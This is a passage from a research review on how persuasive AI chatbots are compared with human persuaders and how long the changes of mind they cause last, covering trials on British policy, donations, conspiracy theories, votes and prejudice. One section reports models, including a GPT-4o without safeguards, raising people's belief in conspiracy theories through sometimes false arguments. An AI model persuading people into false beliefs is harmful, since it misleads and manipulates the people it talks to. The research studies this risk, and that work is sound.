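Hackenburg and a partly different team then recruited much stronger human persuaders to compare with AI. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy stances, then chatted live on a website with a human or an AI persuader without being told which. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted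 with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | None; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants after four rounds; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research; prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
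| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice; £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition; four were world champions. AI still outperformed them, with a confidence interval for its lead of 3.1 to 6.1 points. Among participants who began by opposing the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups.

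A group average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. These estimates are rough because a typical debater had fewer than 20 conversations, and the method pulls them towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce.

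The researchers next tried to close the gap by coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment each time, their deficit shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with AI conversations from all three experiments.)

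What did close the gap was slowing the AI down and shortening its messages. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In a new condition, the AI waited about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day with the formula

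next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the average to match, p is the share of the conversations already collected and M is the AI's average length so far. If the AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of conversations, for example, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. Under these limits the AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

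### Why the models did better

Hackenburg's team argue that the AI won because it could pack more information into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no significant difference between AI and humans. As this explanation predicts, the limits reduced participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points, compared with 6 or 7 for enjoyment and feeling understood.

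As in the earlier British experiments, this evidence does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers limited speed and length together, which also left the AI less room for explanation and examples. They did not randomly assign the number of claims, and a persuader may be able to make more of them when the listener is already receptive. The coached debaters also fit the theory poorly. Their 54 per cent increase amounted to 1.6 claims, which implies a total of 4 to 5 per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12.

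Experiments that vary the instructions give mixed support to the idea that more information makes a model more persuasive. When Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides' groups fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. But Chen and colleagues reused the earlier British experiments' instruction telling models to use information, and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that a ban on facts may make a model worse in general, which would exaggerate the importance of facts in the Canadian and Polish results. The volume of information is still the best available explanation for AI's lead over humans in typed conversation, but it is a poor basis for predicting that any given model will persuade more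 people if it adds more claims.

It is also unclear how making many claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

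### Petitions and donations

In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. The eight petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Donations to the organisation behind the petition rose by 8 pence on average, or 4.9 per cent of the bonus participants could donate.

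Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of only 0.05. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because 15 data points are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment, which randomly assigned eight persuasion strategies, provides stronger evidence. The strategy built on information about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

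One explanation is that persuading and mobilising involve different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. A supporter doesn't need more facts about nuclear weapons to sign a petition against them, but may need a prompt to do so now. A test that measures only attitudes would miss the extra signatures.

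The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral chat, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

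Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves in practice, an approach that had changed behaviour in the petition study. So information can move people to act if it is about the action. However, participants were giving up only part of an unexpected pound, which is much easier than parting with £36 of one's own money, roughly the average per donor in AppcoUK's totals. The effects on both attitudes and donations were also much smaller when the researchers contacted participants again months later.

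### Choosing the right comparison

Comparing a chatbot with a neutral chat shows whether it persuades at all. A campaign deciding how to spend its money needs to compare the chatbot with adverts, and to know what each costs and how many people would willingly start and finish a chat. A regulator asking whether models have overtaken human persuaders needs a comparison with skilled, motivated people. In the study by Hackenburg's team, the models' lead over ordinary Prolific workers was 8.2 points, nearly twice their lead over debaters. To show whether a chatbot can get people to sign something or give money, a study has to measure those actions directly.

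The results against humans also come from one medium, typed chat between strangers, which suits a fast writer. The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. The website also slowed them, because they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Participants were paid for their time, so they had reason to read replies of nearly 300 words that many people would skim or abandon on their own phones.

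In spoken conversation, the AI would lose much of its advantage in speed, but it might still be more persuasive than people. Hackenburg's team cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so a human face and voice may add less than expected. They are more cautious about relationships, because their persuaders had never met the people they were trying to convince. The AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

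## Measuring whether a change of mind lasts

Nearly all the effects described so far come from questions people answered within minutes of a conversation. But a campaign needs a change of mind to last until polling day, and a health service needs one to last until the appointment. Hackenburg's teams have therefore asked the same people the same questions again, after one month in one study and up to ten months in another. Their figures are easy to misread, partly because many participants drop out before the follow-up.

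### Planning the follow-up

The best time to ask again depends on the decision that the persuasion is supposed to influence. If a chatbot talks to voters three weeks before a referendum, a three-week follow-up is the one that matters. But a single follow-up cannot show whether the effect is still shrinking. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a study that surveyed a panel of 2,588 people five times to track the effect of messages about climate change for up to ten weeks. However, each repeated survey reminds people of the subject and of their last answer. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to one follow-up date, so that some answer after a week and others after six months.

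Participants who recognise the second survey as part of the first may repeat their old answers or try to please the researchers. The precautions for a single session, such as a broad but truthful description and questions on other subjects, help here too, and the invitation should not mention the chatbot. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, reports 18 experiments with written messages, videos and question wordings. As further precautions, he randomly changed the layout of the answer options in some experiments and gave half the participants an extra opinion article in one. These changes made a negligible difference, so people were probably not just remembering what they had ticked or what the researchers hoped to hear.

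When researchers reveal a chatbot's concealed aim after the conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, people remember the explanation along with the conversation. A follow-up may therefore understate how long persuasion would last if the aim stayed hidden.

The control group should stay untreated until the last follow-up. If researchers let these participants talk to the persuasive chatbot after the immediate questions, out of fairness or to collect more data, they can no longer tell how opinion would have moved without it. Several months of news can easily move opinion further than a conversation did. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports a different measure, which predicts people's beliefs about a month later from how much those beliefs changed in the first session. According to the paper, this is not a causal effect, because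 the measure includes immediate change from any source.

Follow-ups also need many more people than immediate tests, because the remaining effect is smaller and people's answers drift further apart over time for unrelated reasons. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula and assumes that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points at follow-up and that 60 per cent of participants return.

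| Effect to detect | Standard deviations of changes | People needed per group | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points, immediately | 14 and 11 | 31 | 31 |
| 3.6 points, after a month | 20 and 20 | 484 | 807 |
| 1.9 points, after many months | 20 and 20 | 1,738 | 2,897 |

The share of participants who return for a follow-up varies with the delay and the panel. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 924 of 1,104 participants (84 per cent) returned after one week.

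### Retention and how it misleads

Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people. If a chatbot moved people by 8 points and they are still 2 points above the control group a month later, retention is 25 per cent. The ratio makes it easier to compare treatments of different strengths, but it can be misleading in several ways.

The most common mistake is to measure the immediate effect and the later effect on different groups of people. Suppose a chatbot immediately moves half its users by 12 points and the other half, who follow politics more closely, by 6, for an average of 9. If only that second half return for the follow-up, and they are still 4.5 points above the control group, their retention is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 75 per cent. Dividing by the original average of 9 gives 50 per cent, which understates their retention. Both of Hackenburg's teams avoided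 this mistake by recalculating the immediate effect among those who returned. The result still describes only the sort of people who answer follow-up surveys.

A small immediate effect makes the retention ratio unstable, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error in that number. In one of Coppock's experiments, on national and ethnic identity, estimated retention was 99 per cent with a standard error of 114 percentage points, so the effect could have vanished or doubled. Small samples also make retention hard to estimate. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one and found a difference of 0.107 on its index of persuasion immediately afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later, which would be a retention of 120 per cent. But the first comparison involved about 50 people and the second about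 45. The later figure is compatible with anything from almost nothing to 0.25, so the increase is not good evidence that the effect grew.

Retention can also be high when the remaining effect is negligible. A leaflet that moves people by 0.4 points and keeps all of that effect has a retention of 100 per cent, but hardly matters. In the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's written message and its conversations on the same issues ended up with almost the same effect, although the message looks more durable because it kept 50 per cent of its effect and the conversations kept 36 per cent. The message's effect fell from 6.05 to 3.00 points, and the conversations' from 8.80 to 3.17. In a direct comparison, the conversations' initial lead of 2.94 points shrank by 2.84 (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2). This is a concern for anyone paying for conversations because they persuade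 more than leaflets, although the interval is wide.

Retention is measured for a group, so it does not show whether individuals kept their new views. Coppock points out that retention would be 100 per cent if half the participants changed their minds at once, then changed back before the follow-up while the other half changed theirs.

It is safest to report the immediate and later effects in points, with confidence intervals, alongside the ratio between them. Significance tests alone are not enough. Coppock recalls an earlier experiment in which an effect fell from 0.71 to 0.41 on a seven-point scale after ten days. Only about half the sample had returned, and the later estimate was not significantly different from zero or from 0.71. A reader relying on those tests could conclude either that the effect had disappeared or that it had not faded at all.

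For the same reason, researchers should test separately whether an effect remains and whether it has shrunk, as *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) does with 444 participants after two weeks. Failing to detect shrinkage does not rule it out. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an effect of 0.187 scale points both immediately and after 14 days, with "no detectable attenuation", but the confidence interval for the change extends about 0.09 points in either direction, so the effect could have shrunk by almost half.

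### When people do not come back

If equal numbers of similar people leave the treatment and control groups, the comparison is still fair. But the treatment can affect who returns for the follow-up, which is called differential attrition and can bias the result. The treatment can also affect who drops out of the first session, but far more people go missing over several months, so the possible bias is larger.

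Researchers usually start by comparing the share of each group that returns for the follow-up survey. Equal shares are some reassurance that dropout hasn't biased the result, but one group could still have lost opponents of the position while the other lost supporters. Researchers can check for this by also comparing the starting attitudes of those who returned.

Reweighting corrects for differences that the researchers recorded. If half of the initial opponents return and four-fifths of the supporters do, each returning opponent counts 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times and each returning supporter 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times, which restores the original mix. This assumes that the opponents who returned resemble those who did not. If only the angriest opponents stayed away, reweighting cannot make up for their missing answers.

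Researchers can calculate bounds on how high or low the effect could be, which requires fewer assumptions than guessing what the missing people think. A common method, Lee bounds, trims the group with the higher return rate until the two rates match. Suppose 400 of 500 treated participants return, with an average change of 6 points, and 360 of 500 control participants return, with an average change of 1. The simple estimate of the effect is 5 points, but the treatment group includes 40 extra people, and researchers can't tell which ones they are.

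- If they are the 40 who rose most, by 30 points on average, the other 360 rose by (400 × 6 − 40 × 30) ÷ 360 = 3.3 points, and the effect is 2.3.
- If they are the 40 who fell most, by 18 points on average, the other 360 rose by (400 × 6 + 40 × 18) ÷ 360 = 8.7 points, and the effect is 7.7.

A gap of only eight percentage points in return rates has turned an estimate of 5 into a range from 2.3 to 7.7. The method also assumes that the treatment does not make some people more likely to return and others less likely.

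A simpler option is to assume that everyone who dropped out still holds their original opinion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for first-session drop-outs. The adjustment was minor there because only a few per cent were missing. At a follow-up where 40 per cent are missing, it would shrink a 3-point effect to 1.8 points.

### After one month and after ten

The table shows both long follow-ups by Hackenburg's teams. All effects are relative to a control group and come from people who answered at both times.

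| Treatment | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp, 95% interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ten issues | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| GPT-4o, wider set of issues | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| Newer AI models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

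The two lower rows come from the experiments with debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people again rated the issues they had discussed, most about ten months after the conversation. The published totals imply a return rate between 40 and 69 per cent.

AI's effect had become small but was still detectable. An effect of 0.4 points, the lower end of the interval, would matter only in a very close contest. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but it may not have been zero, because its interval extends to 1.9 points. AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

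The evidence for AI's lead is good, because return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups and the lead held under both reweighting and bounds. But the 1.9-point figure also depends on who returned from the control group, which can't be checked by comparing the AI and human groups. The follow-up was not preregistered, although the researchers reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

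An effect that survives for months is hard to explain as inattention or politeness towards the researchers. Hackenburg's team also found no sign that AI's effect faded faster than the human persuaders' did. Faster fading would have fitted a prediction from psychology, since people tend to hold on to opinions for longer when they have thought them through, and AI's long, instant replies left little time for counterarguments. However, the difference between 14 and 5 per cent is not firm evidence that AI's effect lasts longer, because the intervals for the two groups overlap too much.

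Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave this time. AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so as much as a third of the original lead could have remained. This fading matters less to a charity seeking single donations, because it keeps the money already given, than to one that wants monthly donors.

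### How fast the effect fades

The simplest model of fading is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same proportion of its remaining size every month. Its speed can be expressed as a half-life, the time the effect takes to halve:

half-life = time × log(0.5) ÷ log(share remaining).

With 36 per cent of the effect left after one month, the half-life is log(0.5) ÷ log(0.36) = 0.68 months, or about three weeks. With 42 per cent left, it is 0.80 months, or about three and a half weeks. The table applies the same rates of decay to later dates.

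| Time since conversation | Left with a half-life of 0.68 months | Left with a half-life of 0.80 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% | 42% |
| 5 months | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 10 months | 0.004% | 0.02% |

At these rates, an immediate effect of 12.9 points would shrink to at most about 0.002 points after ten months, but the effect in the later study was 1.9 points. An earlier follow-up date would not explain the difference, since even at five months less than 0.2 points would remain, which is below the bottom of the confidence interval. For 14 per cent of the effect to remain after ten months, its half-life would have to be about 3.5 months. But then 82 per cent should have remained after the first month, about twice the share in the earlier study.

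The two results fit together if most of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly or not at all. For example, if four-fifths of the effect halves about every two weeks and one-fifth never fades, 40 per cent is left after one month and 20 per cent after ten. This pattern could arise if people soon forget most of what a chatbot told them but remember one or two points. It could also arise if each person's change fades at a constant rate but the rate differs between people, because the fastest-fading changes would disappear first.

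The comparison cannot prove that the curve bends in this way, because it combines two experiments that differed in several respects. The earlier one used GPT-4o with eight persuasion strategies. The later one used newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, always instructed to provide information, and its conversations were longer. The issues and participants also differed. The effects of the newer conversations may instead have faded more slowly from the start, at a constant rate.

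An experiment that followed the same people throughout gives better evidence that the decay slows. Coppock had Americans read newspaper opinion articles and found that 52 per cent of the effect remained after 10 days and 50 per cent after 30. He calls this early drop followed by a plateau a "hockey stick" pattern. If the effect had kept decaying at the rate of the first 10 days, only about 14 per cent would have remained after 30. The participants read an article instead of talking to a chatbot, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that the effects of conversations fade in the same way. To settle it, researchers would need to measure the effect of one set of conversations at three or more dates.

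### Whether a later rating is enough

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that trials in this field reduce persuasion to short-term attitude change. They prefer a broader definition from communication research, in which persuasion unfolds over time and includes behaviour, lasting changes in belief and new habits of looking for information. They value randomised trials for showing cause and effect, but want researchers to add long-term studies, interviews and close reading of transcripts.

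Wardle and colleagues are partly concerned about people who resist persuasion. They reread conversations from the study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot challenge conspiracy theories, and found that some participants were furious. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer". Wardle and colleagues suggest that such people may have come away more convinced of the theory, or more suspicious of chatbots in general. The angry remarks don't prove that either happened, and they acknowledge that the evidence on such backfire effects is contested.

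Longer follow-ups address fairly well the complaint that studies measure only short-term effects. The conspiracy study returned to participants after two months, and a ten-month follow-up is longer still. The second donation decision also measures behaviour, though the stakes are low. But asking for the same 0 to 100 rating again does not show why 1.9 points remained. Some participants may have remembered a statistic, others may have kept the conclusion and forgotten the reasons, and a few may have read about the issue themselves afterwards. An average can also hide that some people moved away from the chatbot's position while others moved towards it.

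Trials could cover much of this by measuring more at follow-up. Researchers could ask what people remember, whether they checked any of the claims and whether they would trust a chatbot on the subject again. Comparing the answers about trust with the control group's would show whether the conversation had changed that trust. A later survey does less to address another of Wardle and colleagues' objections, that a trial cannot hold the treatment constant when every conversation is different. To find out which part of a conversation stayed with someone, researchers would need to read the transcript and then interview that person.

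## Which changes of mind have lasted: conspiracy beliefs, votes, policies and prejudice

GPT-4o's conversations about British policy lost more than half of their effect within a month, and conversations with newer models had lost about six-sevenths of theirs after up to ten months. In other experiments, Americans who had argued with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory doubted it as much two months later as they did right after the conversation, whereas support for transgender rights fell back within a week. The results differ partly because researchers calculated the remaining effect in different ways and partly, it seems, because of the beliefs themselves.

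### Giving up a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists have argued that such theories meet a psychological need, such as a need for certainty or for feeling unique, so evidence does little to change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier attempts had failed because they argued against a theory in general and missed the particular evidence that each believer found convincing. A language model can respond to that evidence directly.

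In the first experiment, the researchers invited 1,055 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. About 72 per cent counted as believers. The researchers randomly assigned 60 per cent of the believers to discuss their theory with the model and the rest to discuss a neutral topic with it. For the conspiracy discussions, the model had seen each person's rating and reasons and had instructions to talk them out of the belief. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

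Participants' confidence in their theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Afterwards, 27 per cent of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The drop was 12.3 points in a second experiment and 11.0 in a smaller one with a less attentive panel. Confidence fell by 5.8 points even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, although the confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.3 to 11.4.

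The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. At two months, the estimated change since the end of the conversation was 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points either way. If the 14 per cent of participants who did not complete the follow-up had all returned to their original ratings, the effect would still be 12.7 points, or three-quarters of the immediate effect.

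*Science*, which published the article, later attached a warning to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis had not applied the screening rules the article described, and that an error in merging code had added spurious rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that no conclusion will change, and reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

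The corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has data on 748 believers from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. Its summary still reports that people's confidence fell by about 20 per cent from its starting level and that the effect remained two months later. The more exact figures above come from the original article and may change slightly. Only the first experiment had follow-ups, so the two-month result comes from about 750 people and a single model.

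In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied beliefs rooted much more deeply in prejudice. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. A second group had a chat about working from home. A third had the same chat and then read a message that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no evidence against it. The conversation with Claude reduced confidence in the theory by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat alone and by 9.3 points compared with the chat and warning. Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 people returned, and return rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

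How much of the effect remained depends on whether the calculation includes the control group. In the debunking group, average confidence was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. The drop from the starting point shrank from 14.9 points to 12.0, which suggests that 80 per cent of the effect remained. But confidence also fell in the control group over the month, through regression to the mean, because everyone had qualified for the study by giving a high rating.

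Rabb and colleagues therefore report a different figure, 49 per cent. Following Lin and colleagues, they used each person's immediate change to predict that person's change after a month. A coefficient of 1 would mean that all the immediate change remained, and 0 that none did. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* uses the same measure, which is not causal.

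The 49 per cent is less certain than its narrow interval (45 to 53) suggests, because the coefficient can stay above zero even if the chatbot's effect has gone. People whose first rating happened to be too high will tend to give lower ratings both times afterwards, whatever the chatbot said. This is regression to the mean, and adjusting for the first rating removes only part of it. But Rabb and colleagues also compared the randomly assigned groups at follow-up, and belief was still significantly lower in the debunking group. The effect clearly lasted a month, and "about half" is a reasonable estimate of how much of it remained.

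The contrast with the two-month study may also be smaller than it looks. In that study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether belief had changed since the end of the conversation. Measured the same way, participants' beliefs in the antisemitism study had moved back by only 2.9 points.

Claims of election fraud combine a conspiracy theory with party loyalty. For *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Shaye-Ann Hopkins and three colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations tailored to a person's information or to their values both reduced confidence in the claims, compared with an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among those who had been most certain of fraud, perhaps partly because it started higher. These effects were immediate, but Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues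 (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, conclude that such changes can also last.

Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg update their review of persuasion trials as new results appear. As of November 2026, the average effect on false beliefs across nine trials was 0.45 standard deviations. That would be about 9 points if ratings varied as much as they did in the antisemitism study. Debunking in general has a weaker record. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that found only modest reductions in conspiracy belief, with direct fact-checking among the better methods.

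### Being talked into a conspiracy theory

Chatbots can also create these beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who were unsure about a theory, with ratings between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The standard version did about as well in both directions. Very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against it moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

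Nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because leaving them in place would have been unethical. Before the session ended, the researchers told these participants that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that an immediate, explicit correction works, but much weaker evidence about what happens to people who never receive one. The participants were also undecided at the start, so they may have been readier than most people to believe whichever model they talked to last.

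When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The same instruction hardly changed its effect when it argued against a theory. In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite being told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

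### Candidates and policies

Lin and colleagues asked people to rate their preference on a 0 to 100 scale and to say how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The pro-Trump chatbot gave Trump a 2.2-point advantage by the same measure. The equivalent figures were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre in Canada, and 9.5 for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki in Poland. The American chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points.

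About a third of the effect of the American conversations remained more than a month later. That is about one point of the original 2.9-point gap in preference between the two chatbots' groups, or about half a point for each chatbot if they contributed equally. The one-third estimate comes from the same method as the 49 per cent in the antisemitism study, so the same doubts apply. A similar share of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations about British policy remained after a month, even though presidential candidates are far more familiar than most policy proposals.

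Sheen's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), has more follow-up dates than most chatbot studies. GPT-3.5, a much older model, discussed free trade or a legal market in kidneys with participants, using one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (about overall consequences), deontological (about rights and duties), emotional or story-based. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. After seven weeks only the stories had a detectable effect, but after 18 weeks Sheen could still detect a change across all participants taken together.

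The overall effect lasted to week 18, so it would be odd if three kinds of argument had stopped working by week seven. More likely, their effects had shrunk and the separate groups were too small to detect them, while the combined sample was large enough. The result does not establish that the effects of stories last while those of reasons fade, but it is a reason to test stories over longer periods, especially since Hackenburg and colleagues found that evidence worked better than stories in the short term.

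### Prejudice

Prejudice is a negative attitude towards people because of the group they belong to. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with Americans about transgender rights in terms that matched each person's moral values. Support rose on several measures, but a week later the gains had shrunk. The researchers suggest that people may need reinforcement for the change to last.

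Human canvassers have achieved more lasting changes on the same subject. For *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a field experiment with 501 voters in Miami. In doorstep conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers encouraged some voters to see things from a transgender person's perspective. A control group talked about recycling. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people fell between 1998 and 2012, and the effect was still there three months later. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, and the increase remained after voters saw arguments against the law.

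The two studies differ in more than who was talking, so they don't show whether changing this kind of attitude takes a human being. The canvassers met people at home and asked about their own experience, while GPT-4o exchanged messages with survey participants and made arguments that fitted their values. Asking people about times when others had judged them might work better than making moral arguments, whether a chatbot or a canvasser does it.

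The antisemitism study tested whether correcting a false belief about a group also improves people's feelings towards it. On average, favourability towards Jews rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. Among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, it rose by 7.3 points (3.5 to 11.2) compared with the unrelated chat. Using Rabb and colleagues' method of predicting later changes from immediate ones, an estimated 53 per cent of this gain remained after a month, but by then the ordinary comparison with the control group was no longer significant. With so few people, that comparison could easily have missed a real effect, so a lasting benefit is possible but unproven.

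### Television adverts and newspaper articles

The effects of messages that people write for television or newspapers also fade at very different rates. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues describe a field experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. Governor Rick Perry's campaign let the researchers randomise where and when its adverts ran, while they surveyed voters every day. The adverts strongly affected voting preferences in the week they ran, but almost none of the effect was left a week or so later.

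The effects of newspaper opinion articles have lasted much better, with half remaining after a month in Coppock's experiment. *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five articles on members of the public and a separate sample of professionals. The articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect on the public lasted about as well as in Coppock's experiment.

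| Subject | Who or what persuaded | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person chose | Chatbot | 2 months | 16.8 pp | No detectable fading |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Chatbot | 5 to 6 weeks | 13.1 pp | About half |
| US presidential candidates | Chatbot | More than a month | 2.9 pp between opposing chatbots | About a third |
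| Free trade and kidney markets | Chatbot | 18 weeks | All four kinds of argument worked | A detectable change overall |
| Transgender rights | Chatbot | 1 week | Support rose on several measures | A reduced effect |
| Prejudice against transgender people | Human canvassers | 3 months | A large reduction | Effect still present |
| Candidate for governor | Television adverts | About a week | A strong shift in preferences | Almost nothing |
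| Various policies | Newspaper articles | 1 month | About 0.5 points on a seven-point scale | About half |

Chatbots and people have both produced lasting and short-lived changes of mind, so the table does not support a simple ranking of one against the other. Among the chatbot studies, changes to false beliefs have lasted better than changes to preferences between candidates.

### Why some changes last longer

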